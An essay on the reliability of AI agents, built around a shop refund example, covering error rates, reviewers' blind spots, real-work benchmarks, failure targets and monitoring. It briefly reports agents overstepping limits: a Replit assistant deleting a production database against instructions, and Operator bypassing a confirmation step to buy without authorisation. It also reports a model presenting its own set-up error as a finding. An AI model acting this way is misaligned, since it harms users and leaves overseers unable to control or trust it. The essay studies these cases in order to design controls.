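Suppose the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, the clerk catches 40% of those errors, and each check costs 50 cents of the clerk's time. Checking then saves money only if an error costs more than about $42 on average, so the shop should let the agent issue small refunds unchecked and send large ones to the clerk. If the clerk caught 90% of the errors, the threshold would fall to about $19, and the $24 mistake would be worth checking for.

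The formula doesn't account for the damage from systematic errors. If the agent ignores one discount code every time, and 2,000 people return coats they bought with that code, the shop loses $48,000. A daily limit on total refunds, or an alert when the average refund rises, could stop this early without anyone reading every case.

An error rate of 3% may also be optimistic. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* (June 2026) describes tests on business tasks where agents look up company policy, use software and must leave the records in the right state. Fable 5, the best of 28 models, got all five runs right on 57.8% of the tasks. It failed at least one of the five runs on every other task, so at least 8% of all its runs failed. This is a vendor's own test, and ordinary refunds may be easier than these tasks.

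### Whether people catch near misses

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined both the errors that models make and people's ability to spot them. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023 and all now old. The models did additions, solved anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and reorganised information such as schedules. The researchers asked people how hard the questions looked, converted the replies into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, and gave the models each task in 15 phrasings.

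Models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so human intuition was a partial guide to where they would fail. But apart from GPT-4 on the easier science questions, no model was close to perfect even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The researchers describe how models that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". A person who has seen a model get the long additions right would see no reason to check the short one.

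Zhou and colleagues also sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covers refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. The early models were often avoidant. The larger models with more training in following instructions gave correct answers more often, but also gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often. Those are harder for a reviewer to catch than avoidant answers, because anyone can see that a model has not answered.

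In a separate experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right, and they frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. Even on easy questions, the models made errors and people could not be counted on to spot them. Schellaert concludes, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution".

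This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. One question was about the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto, and few people could check the answer without looking it up. A clerk with the order on the screen can check an answer more easily. In METR's study, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed automatic tests, so reviewers who know the work can be demanding.

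Having the evidence at hand doesn't guarantee that people will catch a model's errors. In the 2023 experiment, the Boston Consulting Group consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it, although both groups had the interview notes. The weakness was in how people used a persuasive answer, and a better model doesn't automatically fix that and may even worsen it by making errors rarer. If an agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, a clerk sees about 32 correct ones for every error, and at 0.3% the clerk sees more than 300.

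### What people expect a model to be good at

People also decide which tasks to give a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this choice. They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their beliefs about where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These inferences were consistent enough for software to predict them.

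The researchers then compared the inferences with what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

This is possible because people trust a better model more, including in areas where it does not deserve that trust. Suppose people can give a model any of 100 questions. A weak model could answer 40 correctly, but people trust it with only 20, and it gets 19 right. A strong model could answer 85 correctly. People trust it with 90, and it gets 80 right and 10 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $2, the strong model earns $60 and the weak one $17. If a wrong answer costs $10, the weak model still earns $9, but the strong one loses $20.

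GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, so misplaced trust lets fewer through. The underlying problem is that people judge a model as they would a person. Someone who can explain tax law can nearly always copy a figure from one form to another, so an employer doesn't test for it. That inference is less safe for a model, so a company should test the model on each task before relying on it, including the parts that look too easy to test.

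The shop should also test its reviewers. It could mix 200 refunds with known errors into the clerk's queue, making sure never to pay them. If the clerk caught 80, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, since a clerk who notices a mistaken refund of $9,600 may still approve one of $120.

It can also help to have the clerk work out the amount before seeing the agent's figure, and have the software flag any difference. This takes longer than glancing at a finished answer, but it prevents the clerk from simply agreeing. The extra effort counts against the benefit of using the system. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI.

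### How current systems do on real work

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October 2026. Six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have, and had one attempt per task, without human help.

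Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. The researchers count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of it if a person had submitted it. A report that meets 13 of 20 criteria still needs an employee to find the seven it doesn't meet and fix them. The criteria a model meets may also be the easier ones, so more than 35% of the work may remain.

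One error in that round was a sophisticated near miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra may have calculated the 22% correctly, but a reader would have had to question the set-up to see that the failures came from Astra's own mistake.

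Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model as the reviewer.

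These few tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff both set the standard and judged the work. Other tests of whole projects have had similar results. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work a paying client would accept. Fable 5 reached it on 16.1% of projects in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Eight months earlier, the best agent had reached it on 2.5%.

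AA-Briefcase tests models on office projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but satisfied all of them on only 3% of tasks. Each task has many criteria, so meeting all of them is very hard, and a busy professional might not do it often either.

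Some of the remaining errors are omissions, which are hard to notice because nothing in the answer is wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes an agent that advised a woman on selling her flat. She had moved out in August 2024 and asked whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly found that either date would preserve her right to exclude up to $250,000 of the gain. It did not mention that she would lose this right around the end of August 2027, because the rules require the seller to have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and she waited a year for another buyer, she could lose the exclusion.

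Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks that the unevenness of Fable 5.2 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that this makes the unevenness harder to describe. The tests on real work support this view of what mostly limits such models. But Fable 5.2 still makes some simple errors, and it failed some of the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam.

Epoch's results also include a task on which a model became reliable enough to use. The researchers dropped one basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Charts suit early automation because an employee can check one against the data in a few seconds, and nothing irreversible happens if it is wrong.

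### Near misses and other failures in use

Rabanser and colleagues note that in 2025 an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes software development tools, deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. Unlike a near miss, the result was far from what the user had asked for, and anyone could recognise it as wrong without special knowledge. A better reviewer would not have helped, because the agent could act before anyone could check. It would have helped to give the agent an account without permission to delete the database.

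In another reported case, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's authorisation and bypassed the user confirmation step. This would have been a failure even if it had bought exactly the right product at the right price. The case shows a weakness in relying on an agent to stop and ask before irreversible actions, because the agent can fail to ask. A payment system that refuses to proceed without the user's own click doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

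Air Canada's chatbot made a mistake closer to the refund example when it gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The answer looked right because it came from the airline's own website, so the customer had little reason to check it. Ruling on the case in 2024, a British Columbia tribunal confirmed that companies are liable for the information their chatbots provide.

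*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes another error that looked right. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court, apparently generated by AI. This was formally a case of assistance, because a professional firm stood between the system and the client, but the errors still reached the client. Someone could have found them by looking up each reference, which takes more patience than expertise.

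Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents gives no failure rate unless somebody also records how much people used the system. Ten bad refunds out of 500 is a much higher failure rate than ten out of five million.

### Failure targets, staged release and monitoring

Before a system enters service, industries such as aviation limit how often it may fail, with stricter limits for worse failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A company can apply the same principle with different limits. The shop might accept a small error in one refund in 100, but allow no more than one in 100,000 to go to a stranger.

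A few hundred test refunds can show whether the agent meets the first target. Showing that it meets the second would take about 300,000 correct refunds in a row, so the shop should find another way to meet that target. If the payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, the agent cannot pay a stranger, whatever mistakes it makes. It is usually best to prevent the rarest and worst failures by limiting what the system can do, because tests provide so little evidence about them.

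Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For a refund agent, the conditions would include the currencies, languages and promotions it handles. A good record on full-price orders in dollars is weak evidence about discounted orders in yen. The definition of failure has to cover how the agent acts as well as the result, so a correct refund that skipped the identity check would count as a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks information and passes the case to a person.

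Engineers look for problems in advance with a method called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways in which each part could fail, the causes, the signs by which someone would notice, and the controls that would prevent or limit the harm. For the shop, a simplified list might begin like this:

| Failure | Who would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Refund too low | The customer, usually | An easy way to complain |
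| Refund too high | Probably nobody | A program that recalculates the amount from the order |
| Refund to the wrong account | The customer still waiting for the money | Payment only to the original card |
| Same refund paid twice | An accountant, weeks later | A block on second payments |

Most of these controls are ordinary software. If a program calculates the amount, the agent only has to read the customer's message and identify the order, so it no longer performs the step where the $24 mistake happened. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access like that of "an untrusted service account". They want independent controls that the agent cannot waive.

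With the limits in place, a company can release the system in stages. The shop could first run the agent on old refunds, then let it draft new ones for the clerk, then let it pay refunds under $20 on its own, and raise the limit only if the results stay good. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum level of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a contained pilot into regular use.

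The pilot has to include repeated runs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several did flawless work when they completed the task but failed entirely on another run. A hospital or medical school that had tried such a model only once might have ranked it among the best. Software can detect that a run produced no usable result and retry it, but a near miss gives no sign that a retry is needed.

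After release, someone has to keep checking a sample. Suppose the clerk audits 100 randomly chosen refunds a week and raises an alarm after finding four or more errors. If the agent's normal error rate is 1%, the clerk will raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, the clerk has about a 74% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. These figures assume that the clerk recognises every error in the sample, so an audit should be slower and more careful than routine review.

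When something goes wrong, the company should record it, find the cause, fix it and test whether the fix worked. Aviation and industrial control have long worked this way, and Pan and colleagues expect the practice to carry over well. Other reliability practices need more adaptation. Repairing a machine may mean replacing a worn part, but repairing an AI system may mean retraining the model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. Exposure might be measured in tool calls or hours of work instead of flight hours. Engineers would test an agent with misleading documents and unexpected changes in data, instead of the heat and vibration they use to test equipment.

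Evidence of a model's reliability also goes out of date faster than evidence for flight-control software, which stays the same until someone deliberately changes it and which regulators expect to behave identically every time. A company that rents access to a model may change the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy several times a year. Pan and colleagues say it should document each change and retest whatever the change could affect, because the old results may no longer hold. A company that switches to a better model therefore can't assume that its error rate will be no higher than before.

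Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for formal targets without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing a system too early. They present these scores as an addition to human oversight and monitoring.

### The case for using imperfect systems

A system's errors are best judged against those of the people who would otherwise do the work. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave four accounting tasks to 12 licensed junior accountants. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

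The accountants' low scores show that human work is not a flawless standard. The human raters in Humanity's First Exam also made mistakes on elementary questions. But the accounting study is small and comes from Mercor, which designed the tasks. The tasks were simplified and well defined, the kind of work that models do best. Even if each attempt had been a separate task, twenty correct attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

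A model and a person with the same error rate can still pose different risks. Twelve accountants are likely to make different mistakes, so a colleague can often spot them, whereas twelve copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. Companies also know from long experience that new employees need supervision and tired ones make slips, but they have had little time to learn the equivalent for a model that changes every few months.

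Coding assistants are the best evidence that unreliable tools can succeed. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers have widely adopted them, and credit this to the person who reviews the code before it takes effect. Programmers also have tests and can usually restore an earlier version. This supports using unreliable systems where someone can check and reverse their work. It is much weaker evidence for using a refund agent that acts alone, and weaker still for using one that sets drug doses.

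Waiting for a better system can lead to more errors in the meantime. Suppose a company handles 10,000 claims a year, its staff get 10% wrong, and an available agent would get 5% wrong. If the company waits a year for an agent with a 1% error rate, it makes 1,000 errors that year instead of 500. Its work is also slower during that year, and the errors harm the people whose claims it got wrong as well as the company.

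That argument assumes that the agent's errors are similar to the staff's. If the staff's mistakes are mostly obvious and the agent's are near misses, the agent may produce more undetected errors even though it makes half as many errors overall, and the company may do better to wait or find a stronger check. The company could test this by having the agent and the staff process the same claims in a trial, without exposing any customer to the agent's errors.
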